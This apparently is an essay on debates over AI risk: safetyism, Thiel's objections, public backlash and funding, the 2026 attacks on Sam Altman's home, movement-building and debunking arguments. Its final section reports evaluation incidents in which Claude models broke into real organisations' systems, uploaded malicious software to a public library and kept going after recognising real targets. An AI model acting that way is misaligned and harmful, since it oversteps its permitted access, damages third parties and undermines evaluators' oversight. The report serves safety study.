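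It also leaves out other dangers that AI might reduce. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog, compares a one-in-a-million chance of a killer AI with a 10% chance that nuclear war destroys civilisation this century. If AI made such a war even slightly less likely, that would be a strong argument for developing it quickly, but delay would be well worth it if AI made war more likely.

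Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe to within several percentage points, let alone an eighth of one. People can use the calculation to find out what they disagree about, but a government using it would have to choose most of the inputs by judgment. The calculation also doesn't settle who is entitled to take the risk, and patients who are dying now might accept a gamble that their grandchildren would refuse.

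### Would safety rules create something worse?

Thiel objects mainly to the authority that would enforce a delay. Stopping every company in every country from building a dangerous system would take an authority powerful enough to inspect data centres and punish anyone who cheated. Frightened people might agree to create it and then be unable to get rid of it. Thiel likes to quote a line from the Bible in which people say "peace and safety" just before destruction comes. In remarks quoted by Arc, he says he worries that people desperate to avoid Armageddon won't look closely at the terms of the peace.

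He has some basis for connecting existential risk with global power. In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Apocalypse Now*, his host reads him a passage in which Bostrom says that problems such as nuclear weapons and pandemics need "effective global governance". But governance can mean much less than a world government. International inspectors have visited nuclear sites for decades without ruling the countries they visit. Independent audits and liability for harm, which many safety advocates also want, don't require a global authority.

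The argument, like the calculation, depends on the size of the danger. *EA as Antichrist*, a sympathetic attempt to set out Thiel's reasoning, includes the premise that AI isn't much of a threat because it won't be very transformative. It also includes the premise that AI seems to be the only source of technological growth in the near future, so regulating it would sacrifice a lot. These premises are in tension, because the less AI can change, the less anyone loses by slowing it down.

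Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, finds it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who wants to regulate his investments, but that doesn't refute Thiel's argument. Lichtenberg's better criticism is that if people who propose AI rules are serving the Antichrist, however innocently, nobody can discuss whether a particular rule is any good. Thiel would then be using the fear of an apocalypse to end an argument, as he accuses his opponents of doing.

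Badly designed safety rules create a real danger of concentrated power, but so does having no rules, according to research on AI-enabled coups. A company may still become very powerful if there is no strong regulator. According to Reason, the columnist Ross Douthat once suggested to Thiel that Palantir's surveillance technology could be a tool for the Antichrist.

### Who fits the definition?

Most safety advocates don't behave as though safety were sacred. Many of them support nuclear power, vaccines and self-driving cars, use AI every day, and want to restrict only a few technologies they consider unusually dangerous, such as experiments that make viruses more infectious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two of the three people Thiel considers enemies of science, helped develop transhumanism, a movement to use technology to overcome human limits, including death.

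Some people who worry about AI oppose rules that a safetyist should welcome. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Andreessen's venture capital firm and its allies want to regulate particular uses of AI, while worried people like him warn against it. He wants governments to leave everyday uses alone and guard against what much more capable systems might do.

A person who estimates the chance of extinction at 10% and asks for a delay has made a trade-off, though possibly a bad one. She is a safetyist in Haidt and Lukianoff's sense only if she would accept no chance of disaster, however small, in return for AI's benefits. People who want a halt until someone proves that AI is safe come close to this position, because nobody can prove that any technology is safe. A halt until a system passes specified tests is different, provided that a system could pass them.

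An accelerationist who says that no risk could justify any delay treats speed as sacred, much as safetyism treats safety.

The definition fits the general public even less well. Americans worry most about losing jobs and about people no longer thinking for themselves, neither of which is about safety in the usual sense. People living near planned data centres mostly object to higher bills, water use and noise. Self-driving taxis are an even clearer case. Someone who put safety above everything else would want them on the road as soon as they were safer than human drivers, but the populists Jasmine Sun describes don't care whether they are safer.

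The best evidence that opposition to AI is a form of safetyism is Quinnipiac's finding that most Americans want independent safety standards for AI even if they slow development. But people who accept slower development for the sake of safety may still reject other trade-offs. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had an advantage of only about 12 points. If most people had treated safety as sacred, those proposals would have won almost every time.

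### Solving the problem, or reforming the institutions

Some writers, such as Crawford, accept part of the complaint about safetyism without dismissing the danger of AI. He calls his position solutionism. He wants people who favour progress to acknowledge the risks of AI, help identify them and plan how to solve them, as engineers did when they gave nuclear reactors containment buildings. He thinks safetyism versus anti-safetyism is a false choice. He also opposes a pause in AI development and doesn't want an agency that would do to AI what he thinks regulators did to nuclear power.

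Readers criticized Crawford for different reasons. One said that hardly any optimists opposed safety, only too much of it too soon. Another thought that "solutions" would turn into central planning, which Crawford denied intending. A third made the distraction argument.

Solutionism is attractive because it treats safety as part of making a technology work. But it leaves open what a company should do if its next model is ready before the safety problems are solved. Aircraft makers in that position keep the plane on the ground, and doing so doesn't make them opponents of aviation. If Crawford would also hold back a dangerous AI system, he is closer to supporters of a conditional pause than he suggests. Otherwise, he needs some reason to expect that the solutions will arrive in time.

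*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that limit its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. Many AI executives take only AI's power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's strongest critics also take only its power seriously, and they concentrate on slowing the technology because they too think its capabilities alone will determine the outcome. Defenders of the status quo take only the bottlenecks seriously. They treat existing jobs and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

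Kapoor and colleagues put themselves in the remaining quadrant, which they think has too few people in it. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Andreessen's complaint fits these cases better than it fits Yudkowsky, because the benefits are available now and the danger is modest. Even in these cases, the motive may have little to do with safety, since taxi drivers and lawyers have incomes to protect.

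They also approach medicine differently from both Andreessen and the people who want to slow AI. If clinical trials are what keep new drugs from patients, they argue, we should ask whether trials could be faster and more efficient, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. That could save some of the people who, according to the delay argument, would die waiting for AI, without speeding up AI development. To protect against AI's dangers, they want a broad set of defences that includes alignment and a society that can absorb shocks.

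How much this helps depends on how quickly advanced AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that even transformative technologies such as electricity are "normal" in their sense. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. If it is right, institutions will have less time to adapt, and a delay could be more valuable. But new medicines might also reach patients sooner after each advance in AI, so a delay could do more harm too.

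## Did the people who warn about AI create the backlash, and should they join it?

AI executives who fear a delay in AI development may have increased public support for one. In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. Krugman lists forecasts like this first among the causes of hostility to AI. He thinks the companies made them for money, because investors are drawn to a technology that is about to transform the economy, and employers buy it for fear of being left behind. He says Amodei and Sam Altman noticed too late that the public was listening, and have since tried to soften their predictions.

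Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made a narrower complaint in remarks to the Wall Street Journal that Krugman quotes. He said a company can't say "hey, all white-collar jobs are gone", add that its product might even be a weapon, and then expect to use all the power for its data centres. A town has little reason to give up electricity for a product whose makers say it will take the residents' jobs.

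Jasmine Sun blames both AI companies and safety advocates for the backlash. On jasmi.news, she accepts that the executives may have been honest, but objects that they spoke as if only investors and recruits could hear them. She asks whether they expected everyone to "meekly accept what's to come" after convincing the country that machines as capable as people were on the way. She also thinks safety advocates neglected the worries people already had. When she told some of them in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effect on work, she got the reply "I don't worry much about short-term harms".

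The blog *Artificial Debates* argues that the warnings could do political damage even among people who only half believe them. If AI takes jobs, arms terrorists and might end humanity, a populist will ask why anyone is building it. According to the blog, there is no ready answer, because the industry concentrated on persuading decision-makers and never made its case to the public.

### Do the dates fit?

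The big rise in concern in Pew's surveys came between December 2022 and the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the December survey, and its use spread over the following months, when the pause letter and the extinction statement also appeared. A yearly poll can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that headlines about extinction make people slightly more likely to think AI is dangerous, but people can think that without being hostile to AI.

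Later dates are more useful for testing the theory that warnings created the backlash. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, yet the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good was no higher than in March. Fear for jobs fits the theory better. The share of people expecting fewer jobs rose sharply between two Quinnipiac polls, and Amodei made his forecast in the time between them. But employers were also adopting AI during that year, and people could see that it was getting better at office work.

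Fear of AI job losses also predates Amodei's forecast. Most adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs when Pew asked in 2024, and few Americans were optimistic about AI and jobs in the 2018 survey that Noah Smith cites. Amodei can only have strengthened a belief that most Americans already held. Disillusionment with technology in general goes back further. *Artificial Debates* reports that the share of Americans who thought digital technology made the world a better place fell from 65% in 2000 to 51% in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded.

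Judging by the reasons people give, warnings about extinction explain very little of the hostility to AI, and warnings about jobs probably explain some of it. The graduates who booed talked about work, art and the environment, and people who oppose a nearby data centre mostly mention bills, water and noise. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

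People can forget where they picked up an idea, though. A student who has never heard of Amodei may have seen Bernie Sanders's video of executives predicting the end of her career, so the executives' influence could be larger than people's stated reasons suggest. It is also unclear whether staying silent would have helped. If the forecast is right, the layoffs would have angered people anyway, and without a warning people would have had less time to prepare.

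### Who pays for the argument?

Each side says the other is backed by money. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes fear of AI as an ideology "backed by billions" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. Marc Andreessen has called efforts to explain AI's risks "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money".

The AI industry has put a lot of money into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Its backers include Andreessen's venture capital firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI search company Perplexity. By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political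 group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic's gift makes an AI company one of the largest known donors to the campaign for regulation. All these figures are for money raised or given, not money spent.

None of this can have started the hostility, because a majority of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023. The industry's money also did little to reduce it. Even before the midterms, Krugman judged that most of the industry's election spending had failed and that accepting the money was starting to hurt candidates.

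Philanthropists have funded safety research and advocacy for much longer, so timing alone can't rule out that they organised the opposition. Better evidence comes from 2025, when 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed ban on state AI laws. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, attributes the result largely to popular opposition, which reached senators through the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. He says the contribution of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to developing the most advanced AI, was tiny by comparison. Leicht is a policy writer who opposes building a movement, so he had no reason to play down what PauseAI did.

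Safety advocates have also struggled to draw large crowds. In March 2026, a protest march called Stop the AI Race went to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, a city with a long tradition of protest, and drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The turnout would probably have been larger if billions of dollars had bought a popular revolt.

### The attacks of April 2026

ABC News (2026) reported that a commission in Indianapolis approved a data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood on 1 April. Ron Gibson, the local councilman, supported it. Just before 1 a.m. on 6 April, somebody fired 13 rounds at his front door while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. Neither was hurt. Opposition to data centres was already widespread in the county but had never turned violent before, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*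 (2026). Gibson didn't change his position after the attack.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted" and had made no arrests by the next day. The only evidence of a motive is the "No Data Centers" note on the doorstep. Whoever wrote it may have been worried about electricity bills, or about something else.

The attack on Altman's home four days later is much better documented, although no court has yet ruled on it. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at about 3:37 a.m. and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Villalobos also alleges that Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair at about 5 a.m. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone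 inside. Nobody was injured.

Police found kerosene, incendiary devices and a three-part document. The first part, "Your Last Warning", said that its author had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. It also said that if the author was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

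The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. California has also charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and he has pleaded not guilty. An FBI official quoted by the Associated Press (2026) called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis. A judge that month set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

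Both sides in court agree that he was worried about AI. Ward told reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against its dangers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). They disagree about whether that worry or his illness explains what he allegedly did, and it could be both. His worry went beyond extinction. In a post that Sun quotes, he wrote that AI executives were "almost nothing like you", which is closer to the language of AI populism.

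Two days after the firebomb, somebody shot at Altman's home. Police arrested two people, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and nothing is publicly known about their motives.

### Was the rhetoric to blame?

Tan calls the firebombing the predictable result of "doomer" ideology and describes Moreno-Gama as a member of PauseAI. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and denied that he was a member in any real sense. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had attended no events and had no role in the organisation.

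Clare Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that another group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he was told it would. The group also admitted that it had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" the year before.

OpenAI's staff disagreed in public about what critics of AI could fairly be reproached for saying. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said that some criticism was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, replied that it was wrong to lump all critics together as doomers and suggest they shouldn't voice their concerns. Wolfe took a milder view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. Altman wrote that he sympathised with anti-technology sentiment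 but that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Sun's position is harder to dismiss than Tan's. She says the attacks were not the fault of safety advocates or critical journalists, but that violence was an expected consequence, especially of the more inflammatory language. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. But a large enough audience will include a few unstable people, and a speaker can foresee that without knowing who they are. That is a reason to choose words carefully, but not to keep quiet about a danger, just as a journalist shouldn't suppress a story about a polluting factory because a reader might set fire to the factory.

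Some rhetoric has gone well beyond describing a danger. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Transformer reported that clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that people ought to go to the AI labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want AI shut down, but listeners couldn't be expected to work that out.

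PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful campaigning prevents violence, because the alternative is desperate people acting alone with nobody to restrain them. This is plausible, but the case that prompted the statement doesn't support it very well, since two groups had told Moreno-Gama that they wouldn't tolerate violent talk and the attack still happened. Transformer makes the better argument that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to many attacks on oil executives. The comparison is imperfect, because few climate scientists say everyone might be dead within ten years, and somebody who believes that has less time to wait for politics to work.

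### Should safety advocates build a movement?

Leicht had warned about this kind of association in September 2025, when some safety advocates, frustrated by their lack of influence in Washington, were starting to build a popular movement. He mainly objected that they wouldn't be able to control it. Most people who want AI regulated are not thinking about misaligned superintelligence, so a movement would have to recruit them through their worries about jobs, inequality or the environment. Those causes are easier to understand and to campaign on, and would gradually take over the movement.

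He thinks it is especially hard to keep a crowd focused on safety because the right policy keeps changing. A movement formed to halt AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be demanding something unworkable, and its members might see any change in the demand as a betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union held a very mixed group together only because it had one fixed goal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and still measure their progress by counting deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no such count for a fall in the risk of extinction.

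His other objection is about credibility. Politicians noticed the opposition to the ban on state AI laws because it seemed genuine. If safety funders had organised it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. Leicht says officials in the Trump administration already watch where safety groups get their money. He fears that if they found funders behind one protest, they would discount all public concern about AI, even when nobody had paid for it. Protesters' mistakes would also damage the credibility of experts who advise governments.

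He would rather see narrow groups that represent particular people, and gives the example of Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could speak for artists on copyright or for workers on automation.

Transformer argues that the quiet approach has already failed. Trump revoked the executive order that safety advocates had helped to bring about, and the industry can outspend them in any contest over access. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's power unless they ally with "constituencies who can lend their power together". He says that Congress will pass something about AI and that whoever takes part will shape it. He blames job losses, surveillance and data centres all on a small group of unaccountable investors and executives. He also says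 that worrying about these problems now doesn't mean that people "don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in *The Terminator*.

Sherman thinks safety advocates have to take "side roads" to reach their goal. Some of the most uncompromising advocates have begun to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, met Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest the following month.

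Events since September 2025 have supported parts of both arguments. Tan's essay confirmed Leicht's fear about association, since 34 messages on a public server were enough for him to blame a whole movement. But he also blamed books and manifestos, so safety advocates would have come under attack even if PauseAI had never existed. Opposition to AI came to centre on data centres, as Leicht's theory of capture would predict, but safety advocates didn't build that opposition. Staying out of popular politics didn't give them control of the message either.

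McCoy's argument is weakest in treating objections to AI as symptoms of one disease. A union that wins a contract protecting its members from automation has solved its own problem and can stop campaigning, but a misaligned AI system would be just as dangerous as before. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate groups can disagree about tactics because they share the goal of slowing global warming. She wondered whether groups worried about AI could agree on a shared goal. PauseAI's American branch tries to avoid this problem by accepting anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever their reasons. That works if people with different reasons want the same policy.

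### A moratorium with several purposes

Data-centre moratoria are the nearest thing opponents of AI have to a common policy. New York's dates from July 2026, and San Francisco followed in October. A moratorium stops new projects temporarily, which many people can support. Residents get relief from higher bills and noise, environmentalists save water, and critics of AI companies' power get leverage over firms that otherwise ignore them. Safety advocates may hope that having fewer data centres will slow the arrival of the most powerful models.

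Suppose a company offers to build its own clean power station, recycle its water and pay the town a large annual sum. Many residents and environmentalists would be satisfied. A power critic might hold out for a share of the profits or a say in how the company uses AI. A safety advocate would gain only the delay caused by the negotiations. If the company builds in another state instead, the residents get what they wanted, but the safety advocate still gains almost nothing.

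People in the AI industry complain to Sun that moratoria push construction into other countries, or even into space. She thinks they are probably right but are missing the point. For someone who wants a say, an inefficient policy that makes a company negotiate may be better than none. But where the construction goes matters a great deal to someone who wants to slow AI down everywhere. Even if a moratorium caused a national shortage of computing power, each company would decide what to cut, and it might cut safety research or service to customers before training of its next model.

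Safety advocates and broader anti-AI groups also disagree about facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with such groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the situation, and gave data centres' water use as an example. Safety advocates who think their allies exaggerate this problem must either correct them and risk losing their support, or stay silent despite priding themselves on candour.

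The alliance could still help people who warn about AI if they treat a moratorium as a bargaining chip. A state could lift it on condition that companies using the new data centres submit their most powerful models to independent testing. Residents would lose nothing by adding that demand to their own. In New York, the Democrat who beat Alex Bores supported both a moratorium and the state's AI safety bill. But someone would have to insist on the testing condition, and residents whose demands about electricity bills had already been met might not hold out for it.

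### Agreeing about Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

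The same organisation was behind the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. It had the support of the heads of the companies at the time, but was now attacking one of them with the help of people who think most safety rules do harm. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, had compared this to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies, and said you might think something was going wrong if that happened.

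Accelerationists and safety researchers can both object to a company that warns about a technology and builds it anyway. But a safety researcher may want Anthropic to act on its warnings and stop, while an accelerationist may want it to drop the warnings, suspecting that they are a way to get governments to restrict its competitors. Both could sign a statement of their shared objection without giving anything up, then immediately lobby against each other. A moratorium would at least commit its supporters to the same action for a while.

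## When does explaining a fear amount to dismissing it?

An accelerationist may suspect that Anthropic warns about AI so that governments will restrict its competitors. This explains the warnings without addressing whether they are true. Safety advocates complain that their critics do this all the time.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a similar complaint in July 2024, after a year of debating AI, often with his friend Yann LeCun, a fellow AI pioneer who worries much less. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers more than a dozen reasons people had given him for not worrying or not acting. He found that many were "not actual sound arguments, but intuitions" of people who felt certain there was no danger. He thinks the stakes are so high that ruling out the danger requires very strong evidence.

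Most of the reasons on Bengio's list are at least about AI. For example, some people told him that chatbots only predict the next word, and he replies that what matters is what a system can do, however it does it. One side is wrong, but both are arguing about AI. The complaint that a critic is dismissing a fear is more serious when the critic talks only about the people who are afraid.

Critics have often explained Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's fear of AI instead of answering it since the two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title is a fair summary of their thesis, but the full version, quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, includes the condition that the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques". In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the argument in three steps.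 Superintelligence could arrive soon. If people build it with today's methods, it will pursue some goal that probably leaves no room for humans, out of indifference, not malice. If its makers have got the goal wrong, it will be too late to correct the mistake.

The subtitle of *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a New Statesman essay (Watkins, 2025), traces Yudkowsky's views to "a very human obsession with death" and fear of a "techno-deity". He may well be obsessed with death, but none of the three steps mentions him, so a reader who accepts the diagnosis still doesn't know which step is wrong. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper thinks "the only question that matters" about a claim like this one is whether it is correct, though she admits that it is tempting to reflect on the author and the cultural moment.

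### Capitalists, cranks and black holes

Ted Chiang's 2017 essay is the best-known attempt to explain fear of AI by class interest. Chiang accused technology executives of projection, which means attributing your own faults to somebody else. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied on Slate Star Codex that he is reluctant to diagnose projection even in patients, because amateurs use it to dismiss real problems. In his example, a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, and a listener suggests that she unconsciously hates them herself. It turns out that the husband has been abusing the children.

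He also shows how easy such stories are to invent. One could claim that physicists imagined black holes, enormous stars that suck up everything around them, because superstars like Einstein had helped science departments suck up money that should have gone to the humanities. Nobody takes this as a reason to doubt black holes. Many Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, but their industry's record of sexual harassment is not evidence about the climate.

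Alexander's most damaging point is that the worry about superintelligence came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and the technology billionaires took it up later. Even if Chiang was right about the billionaires, he had explained why they adopted the idea, not where it came from. Two days later the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) called Chiang's conclusion a non sequitur. Capitalism exists and superintelligence doesn't yet, but that doesn't mean only capitalism is dangerous.

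Some of Alexander's own readers thought he had been unfair. Chiang's subject was capitalism, they said, and he could call it dangerous without calling AI safe. One reader also noticed that Chiang had made a direct argument after all. He had written that superintelligence is such a vague idea that we could just as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that does nothing but prove theorems. Alexander had said in the comments that he would answer a direct argument if Chiang ever made one, so he seems to have missed it while complaining that it wasn't there. (Another reader supplied an answer, which is that a machine that cared only about theorems could prove more of them by turning everything else, including us, into computers.)

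Other critics treat fear of AI as a kind of religion. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski did so in a 2016 talk, and suggested that sensible people can reject some ideas because of the kind of people who hold them. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in January 2017, conceding that surface appearances are useful, "but only to a point". It argued that if two people look like cranks and only one has good arguments, anyone who has heard the arguments can mostly disregard how the two look.

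That is good advice for people who can judge the arguments. Most people can't judge a technical claim about how AI systems learn, and nobody has time to investigate every prediction that the world will end, so people have to rely partly on who is speaking and how often similar predictions have failed. This is a reasonable way to decide what to read, but a poor way to decide whether a government should test AI systems, because a government can pay people to examine the arguments.

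### When an origin does discredit a belief

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Someone has suggested that his ideas about alienation came from this disease. Even if they did, anyone who wants to reject those ideas still has to find something wrong with the reasons he gave for them.

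C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" in 1941 for a common version of the fallacy, in which people assume that their opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he became so silly. Lewis named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle together are longer than the third. "Oh you say that because you are a man," his mother answers, and Ezekiel concludes that he will never need to refute anybody again. Lewis thought we should show that a man is wrong before we explain why he is wrong. If a man thinks he has a large balance at the bank, you have to do the sum to find out whether he does, because examining his psychology can't tell you. If his arithmetic is wrong, you can then ask whether wishful thinking led him astray.

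Lewis's rule is too strict for cases where nobody can check the belief directly. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, imagines that you read a book about events on a distant planet and believe every word. You then learn that it is a novel whose author knew nothing about any distant planet. You should obviously stop believing the book even though you can't check the planet, because the origin of your belief discredits it.

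Kahane says that an argument of this kind needs two premises:

1. Some process explains why a person holds the belief.
2. That process does not track the truth, which means that it would lead people to the belief whether or not it was true.

If both premises hold, the person's belief is unjustified. It could still be true, since the novelist might have described a real planet by pure luck.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the explanation must show that good reasons played no part in the belief. Every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which doesn't count against relativity. Marx's illness doesn't discredit his belief if it only drew his attention to something he had reason to believe anyway, or if he later found good reasons and kept believing because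 of them. A belief's origin matters most when there is no other evidence to judge it by, as with a bare intuition.

An AI catastrophe that hasn't happened can't have caused anyone to believe in it, but that doesn't show the belief is unconnected to the facts. Korman and Locke note in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* that philosophers have rightly rejected crude tests that require a belief to be caused by the fact it is about, because they would rule out all beliefs about the future. Tomorrow's sunrise didn't cause your belief in it, but the Earth's rotation explains both that sunrise and the past ones that led you to expect it. Similarly, a fear about future AI can be well connected to the facts if it comes from how present systems behave and how companies build them. The AI Futures Project objects for a related reason to critics who put some dangers into a category of "speculative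 risk" and then give the whole category low priority.

A successful debunking explanation removes only the evidence that a belief's popularity provided. Suppose a woman estimates from the technical evidence that there is a 5% chance that AI will escape human control. She then hears that most people believe it could. If she thinks people would be twice as likely to believe this in a world where it was going to happen, her odds should double from 5:95 to 10:95, or just under 10%. A sociologist then convinces her that people would believe it just as readily if it were false. Public opinion is then not evidence either way, so she should return to 5%. She has no reason to go lower, because the sociologist has not addressed the technical evidence behind her first estimate.

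### Testing one belief

Suppose the belief that advanced AI could escape its developers' control is popular because people distrust billionaires. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey gave little support to this explanation, but it can still serve as a test case.

For distrust to discredit the fear, it has to produce the belief whether or not the belief is true. For some people it probably does. A man who believes the worst of anything a billionaire sells would think AI uncontrollable even if engineers had built a perfect off switch. For others, distrust is relevant evidence, because whether a company keeps control of its systems depends partly on how carefully it tests them and how honest it is about failures. Bengio illustrates this with the drug thalidomide and with fossil fuels, where companies' profits conflicted with public safety. Someone who remembers those cases has some reason to expect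 carelessness from AI companies, but she can't infer from them whether an AI system could resist being switched off.

Distrust of billionaires also doesn't explain why Bengio himself is worried. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", so wishful thinking should have made him less worried. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the arguments for years without taking them seriously. He changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT that AI was moving faster than he had expected, and began to think about whether his children and grandchild would have a life in 10 or 20 years.

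Bengio says love for his grandchild made him pay attention to arguments that already existed and that anyone can examine. An opponent who explained away his belief in the danger by that love would repeat the mistake of explaining away Marx's ideas by his skin disease. Still, people aren't always right about their own motives, and fear for a child can make a danger look bigger than it is. That is a good reason to judge the size of the risk by evidence that doesn't depend on Bengio's state of mind.

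Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He trusts the figure about as much as economists' long-term forecasts, and thinks it is an important signal but not enough to base policy on alone. The survey is now three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. The typical researcher also thought such a disaster unlikely, which safety advocates sometimes leave out when they quote the survey.

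An expert survey has a deeper weakness as a reply to a debunking explanation, because it records more people's beliefs, and a critic can ask where those beliefs came from too. Researchers read the same warnings as everyone else, and people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to enter the field. Experts know far more about the technology than the public does, so their opinions are probably more accurate, but evidence about how AI systems behave would be a stronger reply.

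### What happened when models reached the real internet

Before releasing a model, companies test how well it can carry out cyberattacks, usually by asking it to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four such exercises that had gone wrong. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Four Claude models, one in each exercise, broke into real organisations' systems.

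In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Another model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. A third identified its surroundings as real and stopped, but it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points in the exercise.

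In its first account of these events, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic judged that they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 partway through the exercise and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the exercise without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

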